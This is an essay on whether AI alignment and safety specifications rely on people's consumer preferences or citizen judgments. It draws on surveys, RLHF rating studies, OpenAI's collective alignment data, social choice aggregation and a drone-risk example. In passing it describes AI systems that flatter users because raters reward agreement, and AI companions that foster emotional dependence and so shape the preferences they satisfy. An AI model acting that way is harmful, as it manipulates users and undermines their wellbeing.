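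People can also oppose the law for the same reason they approve of the sacrifice, which is to save lives. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary cars kill 1,000 people a year, that self-driving cars would kill 100, and that making them sacrifice passengers would save another 5. A law that delayed the switch by one year would lead to 900 more deaths, and the sacrifice rule would take 180 years to save that many people. Bonnefon and colleagues don't report their respondents' reasons, so we can't tell how many thought of this and how many were just afraid for themselves. They also caution that attitudes to such a new issue may change.

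A Czech survey compared the passenger's point of view with the voter's (Zackova and Romportl, 2018, *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*). It described a man who steps into the road outside a narrow tunnel, slips, and blocks the way. The car must run him over or hit the wall and kill its passenger. One randomly chosen group imagined sitting in the car, and the other imagined voting in a plebiscite on how self-driving cars should behave in such situations.

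Of those sitting in the car, 73.3 percent would have it kill the pedestrian, compared with 79.7 percent of the voters. If the two groups had the same views, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time, so the survey doesn't show a difference. The gap also went against the idea that people protect strangers more when they think as citizens. Among women, 35 percent of those in the car chose to die themselves, while 18 percent of those voting chose to have the driver die. A person may feel entitled to give up her own life but not to vote for someone else's death. If Bonnefon's respondents felt the same, they could sincerely have praised the sacrifice and rejected the law.

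Zackova and Romportl recommend the voting version for public consultations because gender and some personality traits were associated with choices among people who imagined sitting in the car, but not among voters. This is a reason to think the voting version is less distorted, but it doesn't show that voters were considering what was right for everyone, since many presumably pictured themselves as the driver.

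The best-known project of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website built by MIT researchers where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports that millions of participants chose between two groups drawn from 20 types of character, including pregnant women, homeless people, criminals, executives, doctors, dogs and cats. The participants usually judge as bystanders whose own safety isn't at stake, so their choices are not consumer preferences.

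It would still be a mistake to base a traffic law on those choices. A participant who has to kill either a doctor or a homeless man might spare the doctor, yet be appalled by a rule requiring cars to identify people's occupations and act on them. Participants can't reject the comparison on the website. The preference for sparing the doctor is also an external preference of the kind Dworkin wanted to exclude, because it is about how much other people's lives should count. Bonnefon's respondents approved of an act but opposed a law requiring it, and the Moral Machine records only views about acts.

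### Ratings, votes and open answers

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback have mostly relied on raters' comparisons of answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that a comparison doesn't record why the rater chose an answer or how strongly she prefers it, and doesn't let her separate her personal preference from her view of the public good. If she enjoys a sarcastic answer but thinks that a chatbot used by schoolchildren shouldn't be sarcastic, the developer can't tell from her choice which of these views it reflects.

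Some researchers try to remove the ambiguity by telling raters which role to take. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries and published a dataset called Community Alignment, for which they recruited 3,603 paid raters. They told the raters to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences", and then to rank answers by "personal preferences, values, and interests". The first instruction looks like a request for consumer preferences, but the second could also elicit citizen preferences, because a rater's values may well include a view about what chatbots should tell everyone.

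People mention different qualities when they explain a choice between answers than when they write general principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares keyword counts in HelpSteer2, where raters gave reasons for preferring one answer to another, and PRISM, where people described how an AI system should behave in general. Fairness came up in 0.7 percent of HelpSteer2 records and 11.5 percent of PRISM records, and safety in 2.5 and 10.7 percent. Directness was more common in HelpSteer2, at 14.2 percent, than in PRISM, at 8.3 percent.

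One would expect this if people think more like citizens when they write rules. But the two datasets come from different people doing different tasks, and most requests to a chatbot don't involve fairness. A better test would have the same people judge answers to a set of questions and then write a rule for those questions.

PRISM asked for a rule in its question about principles. It told 1,500 people from 75 countries to imagine giving an AI model core principles that it would always try to follow, but didn't specify whether the model was for their own use or for everyone's. A request for short answers could therefore be a preference about the person's own assistant or a proposal for everyone's. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the replies and found that 49 percent asked for truthfulness, while most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter. Some people requested safety guardrails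 and others rejected them.

In many replies, people also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which lets them state both kinds of preference at once. A person might want a foul-mouthed assistant for herself and a polite one as the default for strangers. The Model Spec can accommodate both preferences because users can override its defaults, but a comparison between a polite answer and a rude one can record only one of them.

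In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's. Anthropic then trained a model on principles that drew wide agreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for attempts to make constitutional AI more participatory and found only one, which had included only US citizens. Because participants voted on general rules, their votes are better candidates for citizen preferences than ratings of answers are. But a vote without a stated reason could still reflect what the voter wanted from her own chatbot.

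Asking people why they like an answer doesn't by itself show whether they are judging it as citizens or as consumers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people evaluated answers to political questions and explained in their own words what they liked or disliked. The answers included a chatbot's default reply, a balanced one and a one-sided one. A conservative who likes a balanced answer on abortion may think that companies shouldn't take sides, or may just be relieved that this answer didn't take the other side. The explanations help distinguish these reasons only if respondents say which one applies.

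The table applies the four tests to these exercises and to the study OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI asked each participant for a personal ranking, a ranking for the world, and criteria for a good answer.

| Exercise | Whom the choice affects | Who bears the cost | Answer or rule | Asks for reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of chatbot answers | The rater, or nobody in particular | Nobody | One answer | Sometimes |
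| Moral Machine | Strangers in and around a car | Whoever dies | One crash | No |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anyone who uses the chatbot | Not stated | General rule | No |
| PRISM's question about principles | Not stated | Not stated | General rule | No |
| Evaluation of political answers, 2026 | Whoever reads the answer | Nobody | One answer | Yes, for liking or disliking it |
| OpenAI's personal ranking | Not stated | Nobody | One answer | Yes |
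| OpenAI's world ranking | Everyone | Not stated | One answer | Yes |
| OpenAI's criteria | Whoever asks that question | Not stated | Rule for one question | Criteria serve as reasons |

The surveys in the table are weakest on costs. None of the chatbot exercises asked respondents to give anything up, even hypothetically, whereas Bonnefon and colleagues at least asked people whether they would ride in the car. No survey in the table combines an effect on everyone, a general rule and a request for reasons. OpenAI's world ranking covers effects on everyone and asks for reasons, but it concerns single answers. Collective Constitutional AI covers general rules but doesn't ask for reasons.

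### OpenAI's two rankings

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) collected 18,384 assessments from 1,012 people in 19 countries. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each assessment concerned a question someone might ask a chatbot, with four possible answers. OpenAI's researchers generated three of the answers to express different opinions about how best to reply and took the fourth from GPT-4o, one of the company's models.

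Participants followed a fixed order. They flagged any answer they found unacceptable, then ranked all four answers by their own values and preferences and explained why. Next they ranked the same answers by what would be best for the world overall, and again explained why. They then answered questions about how much the prompt mattered and how likely they were to ask it, before rating and writing criteria for a good answer.

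No other study in the table separates the two viewpoints in the same person. Even so, the personal ranking does not record consumer preferences alone. In 41 percent of assessments, participants said they were not at all likely to ask a chatbot such a question. Someone who ranks answers to a question she does not expect to ask is mostly expressing an external preference, about what other people should read.

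The "best for the world" ranking isn't quite a citizen preference either. It invites people to consider consequences, as Nyborg's citizens do when they rank outcomes for society. A participant might believe that a chatbot telling people to stop eating beef would reduce how many eat it and so make the world better, but also that no company should use its chatbot to change the diets of millions. The ranking records only the first belief, because OpenAI didn't ask participants what rule chatbots should follow.

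OpenAI's 2025 post reports only on the rankings people made according to their own preferences. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. They agreed most about honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80 percent figure is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec because developers had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. OpenAI notes that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

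OpenAI acknowledges that the study recorded what each person preferred for a particular prompt, which may leave out wider effects on society, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. Participants also judged answers in isolation, so they could ask for fewer limits on erotica, for example, without having to consider children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

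OpenAI's staff then reviewed proposals drawn from the participants' answers and asked, among other questions, whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. They adopted some changes and deferred or rejected others. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority. It also says that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text. But the public supplied only preferences about answers, while employees decided what was acceptable for society. OpenAI did not go back to participants with the final proposals, so they could not judge the proposed rules.

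### Fourteen people on beef

The data that OpenAI released includes the participants' world rankings. One prompt was "Should people stop eating beef in the world". Answer A listed environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and left the decision to the reader. Answer B defended eating beef as a personal right. Answer C said people should keep eating it for the sake of their culinary heritage, and answer D said they should stop because cows are sentient.

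Fourteen people assessed these answers. Eight gave the same ranking for themselves and for the world. Four gave rankings that differed only in ties, for example by placing A above B for themselves but equal to B for the world. Two reversed the order of at least one pair.

Neither reversal is good evidence of a conflict between consumer and citizen preferences. One participant ranked answer C first for themselves and last for the world, but explained the second ranking by saying that C had nothing to do with stopping eating meat, which is a complaint about relevance. The other had marked all four answers unacceptable, explaining that "we all deserve good things", which suggests they took little care with the task.

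Changes in ties can still matter when someone adds up the rankings. In the personal rankings, seven people put A above B, six put B above A, and one ranked them equal. In the world rankings, eight put A above B, three put B above A, and three ranked them equal. A wins either way, but by five votes in the world rankings and only one in the personal rankings, where one person changing sides would have reversed the result.

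Fourteen people's responses to one prompt can only illustrate what the data contain. The fixed order may also have made the two rankings look more alike than people's views are. A participant who has just ranked four answers and explained why can finish sooner by repeating the ranking, and OpenAI paid per submission. One of the fourteen gave the same reason twice, word for word. Other participants might have inferred from being asked again that they should change their ranking, which would make the two look less alike. OpenAI could measure both effects by having half the participants rank for the world first.

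Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two rankings across the whole dataset, though it wouldn't be difficult. Four answers make six pairs, so the 18,384 assessments give 110,304 pairs. A researcher could count the reversals and see whether they are more common for questions that affect other people, such as requests for political advertising, than for questions about someone's own life.

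### How criteria become weights

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's second publication on the study, covers the criteria instead of the rankings. Participants saw six ready-made criteria for each prompt and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant the model should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and the size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated these. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

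The version called CoVal-full keeps all of these criteria, including those that conflict. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues give each criterion a weight,

weight = (mean rating) × n^(1/4),

where n is the number of people who rated it. They add up the weights of the criteria that the answer satisfies and divide by the highest score any answer could achieve.

Suppose that 16 people rate "present both sides" at 4 on average, and one person writes "cite a study" and rates it 10. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the shared criterion has a weight of 4 × 2 = 8. The fourth root of 1 is 1, so the criterion with one supporter has a higher weight, 10 × 1 = 10. The weights would have been 64 and 10 if Hitzig and colleagues had added up the ratings, and 4 and 10 if they had used the plain average.

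The fourth root is therefore a compromise between averaging and adding, but much closer to averaging. As with the residents' answers about the park, averaging suits judgments and adding suits interests. A formula between the two can't be exactly right for either judgments or interests, but the ratings probably contain both. Hitzig and colleagues say their rule is not the only way to combine the ratings and may not be the best.

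The formula can also give a bitterly disputed criterion the same weight as one nobody cares about. If eight people rate a criterion at 8 and eight rate it at −8, the mean is zero. And if ten people each write the same demand in slightly different words and rate it at 6, they create ten criteria with a total weight of 60, whereas a single ready-made criterion that all ten rated at 6 would have a weight of about 10.7.

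The shorter version, CoVal-core, merges criteria that repeat one another and keeps up to four that are highly rated and compatible. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the result often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

They tested the scores on new answers to 140 prompts with 982 people, 297 of them new to the study. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In about three-quarters of pairs, the scores ranked the two answers in the same order as the crowd did on average. So the criteria capture something about why people prefer one answer to another, but the test doesn't show which kind of preference it is.

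The wording of some criteria is more informative. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn him about the legal penalties and challenge the stereotype. The manager hadn't asked for that, and it benefits women who will never see the conversation. A participant who imagined being the manager and wanted only what he asked for would not have written such criteria. In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, and one criterion in the core set requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. This criterion expresses both a judgment about what is right and a preference about what a stranger should hear when discussing their own beliefs.

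### Raters as graders

A person paid to rate chatbot answers may judge them against a standard, as a teacher marks essays, rather than by what the rater would want as a consumer or think best for the country as a citizen. The rater might look for the answer that is clearer, better balanced or closer to what the employer seems to want.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgments, raters who provide independent evidence about moral, social or other facts, and raters who have some authority of their own to decide, as representatives of the wider population. A grader belongs to the first group, someone whose judgment about a public rule is worth averaging with others' belongs to the second, and only raters in the third group resemble voters.

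Companies have often recruited people suited to grading. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in work on GPT-3, screened for raters who agreed with one another at a high rate (76 percent). Researchers at Anthropic chose people who wrote well, expecting them to be better judges of which answers were helpful and harmless. Both are sensible ways to hire graders, but the views of people selected for agreeing with one another are very weak evidence of public opinion.

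Responses to the beef prompt suggest that participants were grading the answers. They praised an answer for having "the right balance", for being comprehensive or for being better written. Only two of the fourteen explained their personal ranking by how an answer would affect them, and one of those two objected to a model that "gives me orders". Nobody mentioned whether they ate beef. If most participants used the same standard of quality for both rankings, the rankings would agree whether or not their consumer and citizen preferences did.

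OpenAI's procedure may have encouraged this. Participants first took a quiz on writing good criteria, which taught them to tell objective criteria from subjective ones and to spot a weight that was too large. OpenAI also said it might pay bonuses for thoughtful, high-quality submissions. In 29 percent of assessments, participants said the question had a single correct answer, and it is natural to grade answers to such questions. But the criteria for answering the sexist manager and the parent show that participants also applied their own moral views.

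What counts as a mistake also depends on the rater's role. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises studies in which raters rewarded features they hadn't been asked to judge. They preferred answers that agreed with the user, and they judged assertive answers to be more factual than those answers were. A grader who gives a false answer a higher score because it sounds confident has made an error, but a consumer who likes being agreed with hasn't, since she knows what she enjoys, even if she may regret it later. A citizen might think that chatbots shouldn't flatter anyone, including her. A developer who trains a model on the rating alone can't know whether to correct the preference behind it, satisfy it, or disregard it when setting a rule for chatbots.

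People may also discover what they think only when prompted to examine their reasons. In a small study reported in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), five computer science graduate students each chose a CoVal prompt and ranked its four answers, which took about ten minutes. They then worked with a tool that displayed the decisions behind possible answers. One student realised that it was very important to avoid making the model seem human, which the ranking had not revealed. Five students who already had views on AI alignment don't represent the public, but a ranking made in a few minutes may record a judgment that the same person would revise after considering the reasons for it.

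Coyne recommends that developers split rating into separate dimensions and decide what role raters should have in each. For an answer about beef, developers could ask a nutritionist to check the health claims, people who might ask the question to say whether the answer was useful to them, and a representative group to decide whether a chatbot should urge people to change their diets.

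## Which kind of preference an AI safety specification needs

Coyne advised having different people judge different aspects of a chatbot's answer. The same division helps with safety specifications, because a specification settles several questions and the right input for one may be wrong for another. Suppose an AI system flies delivery drones over a town. Before anyone can prove the system safe, somebody has to decide which harms count, how likely each harm is allowed to be, what the operator may trade against safety, and which choices to leave to the customer.

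### Four decisions in one specification

A drone that falls on a child harms her, but it is less clear whether one that hums over a garden every morning harms the gardener. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people disagree about such borderline cases. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure, such as reported injuries, but a system that optimises for the substitute may neglect actual harm, for example by sending drones over streets where people rarely report injuries.

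The gardener's consumer preference shows how much the hum bothers her. Whether her annoyance belongs on the list of harms depends on what people owe their neighbours, which calls for a citizen judgment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine that most users, when asked, say they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers are a good guide to their own enjoyment, but they don't settle whether the copying wrongs the stories' authors.

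A majority can also misjudge which harms count. If most of the people rating images don't notice that some are demeaning, a system trained on their ratings will probably keep producing demeaning images. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people a harm affects most, partly because they tend to know more about it.

The right input for a limit on the probability of harm depends on who bears the risk. If a customer knows the odds and wants to stand under the drone to catch her parcel, her own tolerance for risk is a reasonable basis for the limit on her risk, but not for the limit on the risk to the family next door. The family's own tolerance is relevant to that limit, but the town also needs a view on how much risk one person may impose on another.

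When rules conflict, a specification needs to rank them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving a self-driving car a "rulebook", a set of rules in which some take priority over others. A rulebook for drones might rank avoiding people above avoiding property, and both above punctuality. Customers' preferences show how much they mind a rule's effects, such as a parcel arriving an hour late. Deciding whether a drone should fly over a playground to avoid that delay also requires a judgment about the safety of the people below.

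The customer's consumer preference alone can determine whether the drone leaves a parcel at the front door or the back. But before leaving a choice to the customer, the town must judge that nobody else has a claim to be consulted. Consumer preferences are therefore useful evidence for all four decisions, but they should be decisive only for risks people take themselves and choices that are theirs to make.

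### Nine hundred users and a hundred bystanders

Suppose the drones have 900 users, each of whom gets a benefit worth 10 a year. Another 100 people never order anything but live under the flight path, where they face a yearly 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed. Each of them would require 60 a year to accept that risk. The sum is

900 × 10 − 100 × 60 = 9,000 − 6,000 = 3,000,

so a cost-benefit analysis approves the drones. They also pass the potential-compensation test, since the users could pay the bystanders 6,000 and keep 3,000.

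A citizen might accept all these figures and still reject the drones, because bystanders bear the risk without being asked while other people get the benefits. Drivers also endanger pedestrians without asking them, and few people want to ban cars, but most drivers are also pedestrians, so much the same people get the benefits and the risks. Another citizen might think the drones' risk to bystanders small enough to impose for the sake of 900 people. The two citizens disagree about what is fair, and more precise figures for the 10 and the 60 wouldn't settle that.

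If the operator charges each user 7 and pays each bystander 60, it collects 6,300 and pays out 6,000. Each user still gains 3, and each bystander gets the amount they said they would require. Many citizens who opposed the drones would probably accept them on these terms, at least if a resident could refuse the money and have the drones fly elsewhere. Once citizens judge that bystanders deserve compensation, the bystanders' consumer preferences are needed to determine how much.

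The sum also protects the bystanders less as the product becomes more popular. With 900 users, the drones pass if each bystander's loss is below 90. With 90,000 users and the same 100 bystanders, they pass if each loss is below 9,000. A limit on each bystander's chance of death doesn't depend on how many people use the drones. If the town allows no more than one in a million, the drones fail with either number of users.

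Bystanders who know that a sum will decide the outcome can also exaggerate. If each demands 100 instead of 60, the total becomes 10,000 and the drone proposal fails. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* describes the same problem with ratings. A rater who thinks an answer deserves 3, and expects two others to give it 6, can report 0 and lower the average from 5 to 4. The median stays at 6 whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But using the median would not protect the bystanders, because more than half of the 1,000 people affected gain 10, which makes the median a gain of 10 however much the bystanders would lose.

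### Consumer preferences throughout

A specification could rely on consumer preferences for everything. People usually know their own interests better than officials or engineers do, and this approach doesn't require them to agree about morality. It also has a theorem behind it, which Harsanyi proved in 1955. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, suppose that every person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and that people share the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of theirs,

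U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The drones pass by 3,000 with equal weights, but fail by 3,000 (9,000 − 12,000) if people who bear a risk they didn't choose get double weight. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining an equal chance of being anyone. Relying on that argument is a judgment about fairness, so even this approach doesn't use consumer preferences alone.

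The main objection is that bystanders don't buy the product, so a developer who learns what people want from sales or user ratings will record the 9,000 and miss the 6,000. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) point out that this kind of error doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Ratings from a million more users would still leave out the people under the flight path. Rodemann and colleagues would rather align AI systems with explicit principles, because they think people are fairly good at stating rational principles but bad at acting on them. That avoids the sampling problem, but somebody still has to choose the principles.

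In principle, the developer could solve this by surveying the bystanders too. The social choice paper defines stakeholders as everyone an AI system will affect, and says that others may need to represent those who can't easily state their preferences, such as small children. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any developer has an incentive to build a system that weighs everyone's preferences impartially. A drone company that served bystanders as faithfully as customers would lose customers to one that didn't, unless a rule bound both companies.

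AI systems can also change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, note that users can become emotionally dependent on AI companions. If a companion makes a user lonely for it and then relieves that loneliness, her wish for more of its company is weak evidence that the companion is good for her. Kanwal and Tran add that asking people about their preferences can change what they prefer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same. A specification that took every preference as given would therefore reward developers for creating the preferences they can most easily satisfy.

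Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able, at least in theory, to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more. An instruction to maximise the sum of people's satisfaction doesn't meet this requirement, because the system can never completely satisfy it. A developer could instead require the sum to stay above zero, but somebody would have to justify zero as the limit.

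### Citizen judgments throughout

The opposite approach relies on citizen judgments for everything. A specification works like a law, since it binds people who never chose the product. Under this approach, everyone it binds can help set it, including bystanders who buy nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a contractualist version, in which the people affected by each kind of AI system negotiate standards for it that must be justifiable to each of them on grounds nobody could reasonably reject.

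This gives the 100 bystanders a stronger position than a sum does, without necessarily giving each one a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do consider a veto for copyright holders, on the grounds that respect for authors requires taking their claims seriously. But if every bystander had a veto, one resident who disliked the company could deprive 900 people of a useful service. Under the contractualist test, that resident would need a reason other people should accept. Disliking the parcels wouldn't be enough, but an objection that they don't justify a risk to the resident's children might be.

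People may fail to agree even after hearing each other's reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system can follow the rules people would have agreed to, and that people should find it easier to agree on rules than on how to rank every possible outcome. This is plausible for the worst dangers, but where people disagree strongly, somebody has to say what they would have agreed to, and that person may have more influence than any of them.

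In practice, most groups end up voting, and majorities can impose their tastes on everyone else. If people voted for their own interests, the drones would win by 900 votes to 100, even if each bystander lost 1,000 instead of 60. With that larger loss, summing gains and losses would count against the drones by 91,000, so the vote would treat the bystanders worse than the sum would. Majorities may also vote on matters that are none of their business, such as whether a stranger's chatbot may swear.

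People seem to want different things from chatbots. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with one common ranking method and 0.04 with another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

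Those numbers probably exaggerate how much tastes differ. The users submitted an average of 59 distinct queries, and the study covered 20 models. If a user compared two models on each query and saw all 20 equally often, each model appeared only about six times for that user. Rankings based on so few comparisons would differ a good deal by chance, even among users with identical tastes. The result also depends on the calculation, as the gap between the two methods shows. But even the higher figure suggests that a chatbot chosen by majority vote would disappoint many of its users.

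### Citizen judgments for the limits, consumer preferences within them

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) combines the two approaches. It predicts that companies will adapt language models to individual users, and proposes a policy framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements to govern this. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale summarise the idea as letting people adjust a model to their liking as long as they don't break certain community values or rules. Each user's consumer preferences would decide everything within the limits that citizens set.

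This is the most convincing of the three approaches, because it relies on users only for what they know best, such as whether they want short answers or a sarcastic tone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that a good assistant serves its user but respects other people, so it might refuse a request to harm someone. OpenAI's Model Spec has roughly this structure, with hard rules and adjustable defaults, although the company's employees decide which rules are hard.

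Someone must still draw the line between limits and choices. One answer is to leave a choice to the user when it has little effect on anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that little is lost in such cases if people disagree and each uses a system that suits them. But people can dispute whether a choice affects others. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write erotic stories that only he will read, and his neighbour is disgusted that such stories exist. The choice is his alone only if her disgust doesn't count as an effect, and whoever decides that has excluded an external preference for moral reasons. Other cases are harder because the effects of many requests add up, as when millions of people ask for help with political messages.

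The line is therefore a citizen judgment too, and a majority could draw it so that almost nothing is left to the user. The other two approaches share this weakness, because someone must still decide to let either the sum of consumer preferences or citizen judgments settle every question, and the latter leaves users no choices of their own. Dworkin's answer to overbearing majorities was to give individuals rights, and a specification can do the same by listing choices that no later vote may take away.

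Consumer preferences inside the limits can also conflict when one default has to serve many people. Separate systems for separate groups might help. The social choice paper compares this to diners going to different restaurants instead of forcing a minority to eat somewhere they dislike. But it also notes that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that several systems with different goals may conflict.

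When people have to share a default, the method for combining their preferences can change the result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys these methods and covers proofs that some violate basic standards for fair aggregation. For example, standard training on people's comparisons can work like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. Suppose three people prefer answer A to answer B, and two prefer B to A. A wins by three points to two. Now the developer adds a slightly worse copy of B, which everyone ranks just below B. A gets two points from each of its three supporters and none from the others, for a total of six. B gets one point from each of A's supporters and two from each of its own, for a total of seven. B now wins, even though nobody has changed their preference between A and B.

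### How a number loses its reasons

A verifier needs a condition it can check. Suppose two residents both want the drones' risk to any bystander kept below one in a million. The first thinks it is wrong to endanger a stranger for convenience. The second lives under the flight path and fears for her own safety. The first has a citizen preference and the second a consumer preference, but the specification contains the same number for both. Sagoff complained that analysts put a price on people's opinions instead of responding to them, and a specification might seem to make the same mistake by reducing those opinions to a threshold.

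The town's reason for the limit, which the number doesn't show, matters once circumstances change. Suppose the operator lets residents choose whether drones may pass over their homes, and one household agrees. The town could relax the limit for that household if it set the limit because nobody had asked the bystanders, but it should keep the limit if the reason was to protect children, who can't consent.

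But statutes contain bare numbers too, and Sagoff had no quarrel with a benzene limit of one part per million. Legislators can give their reasons in debate and vote on the number afterwards. His complaint therefore has more force against some uses of a number than others. Suppose engineers turn the objection to imposing risk without consent into a penalty of 40 per bystander and add it to the sum. With 900 users the result is

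9,000 − 6,000 − 4,000 = −1,000,

and the drones fail. With 1,100 users it is 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000, and they pass. Two hundred more users have outbid a moral objection without answering it, which is what Sagoff feared. A threshold of one in a million can't be outbid, nor can a rule that always takes priority over convenience.

When officials combine many people's answers into one risk threshold, they can lose the reasons behind those answers. Suppose three residents would allow a risk of one in ten million, one in a million and one in a thousand. The average is about one in 3,000, because the most permissive answer outweighs the other two. The median is one in a million. The third resident may have good grounds for accepting more risk, or may have misread the question. Officials can't tell which from the average or the median, but a discussion before the vote could reveal it.

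One remedy is to record the reasons with the rule, as a court publishes an opinion with its ruling. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier because regulators and the public can examine them and challenge their assumptions. That is an advantage over limits hidden in training data. But a proof that the drones meet the one-in-a-million limit is valid even if nobody knows why the town chose that limit, so a regulator would have to require a record of the reasons separately.

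The social choice paper suggests a way to build reasons into training. People who rank a system's answers would also say how well each answer satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to apply each principle separately, then learn how to combine them. Developers could then see whether an answer ranked lower because it was unkind or untrue. However, the method leaves out reasons that aren't on the list, and combining the principles may still turn them into weights.

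Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose a more thorough change. They object that a preference ordering records what people choose but not why, so a moral disagreement looks like a difference in taste. One group may want free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want limits on harmful speech because such speech threatens dignity. Each group could answer the other's argument, but an ordering shows only that they rank the two policies differently.

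They don't think plain written principles solve the problem. For example, when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a chatbot instructed to be helpful could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without the answers. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which. People who contribute principles may also offer slogans, which can express political loyalty as easily as a considered value.

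Edelman and colleagues therefore want "thick models of value", which represent values together with their justifications and their relations to one another. In one existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether it is kind or supportive, rather than which outcome they favour. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate might give the same answer.

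Their approach addresses Sagoff's complaint more directly than a threshold does, because it keeps something that people can argue about. But Edelman and colleagues call such models "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. They warn that people in long conversations with an AI system may adopt its suggestions as their own. This could also happen in interviews conducted by a language model. And a town that has carefully recorded its values, such as that a reply should be kind, still has to choose between a probability of one in a million and one in ten million.

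### ARIA's work on acceptable risk

ARIA has funded research on that kind of choice through its Safeguarded AI programme. Its call for proposals listed deliberation and bargaining as separate problems. This division is useful because deliberation is suited to deciding how much risk anyone may impose on a bystander, and bargaining to deciding how much users should pay for imposing it.

ARIA has since changed the programme's direction. It explains in an updated thesis that frontier AI has advanced faster than it expected, so it redirected £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to tools for building specifications and checking proofs. It also now considers timely international agreement less likely on a "gatekeeper" workflow, in which an AI system could act only after its output had passed a check against a specification. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.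 Without international agreement, a limit set by one country's citizens may not protect them from a system that another country allows.

One of the programme's teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified promising uses for AI. These professionals know where deliveries fail and the consequences of a delay. A specification would also need a judgment about how much risk the industry may impose on bystanders, in this case patients who might miss a dose, to save money. ARIA does not appear to have published a risk threshold set by the public, or a method for telling whether people who propose one are considering their own interests or everyone's.
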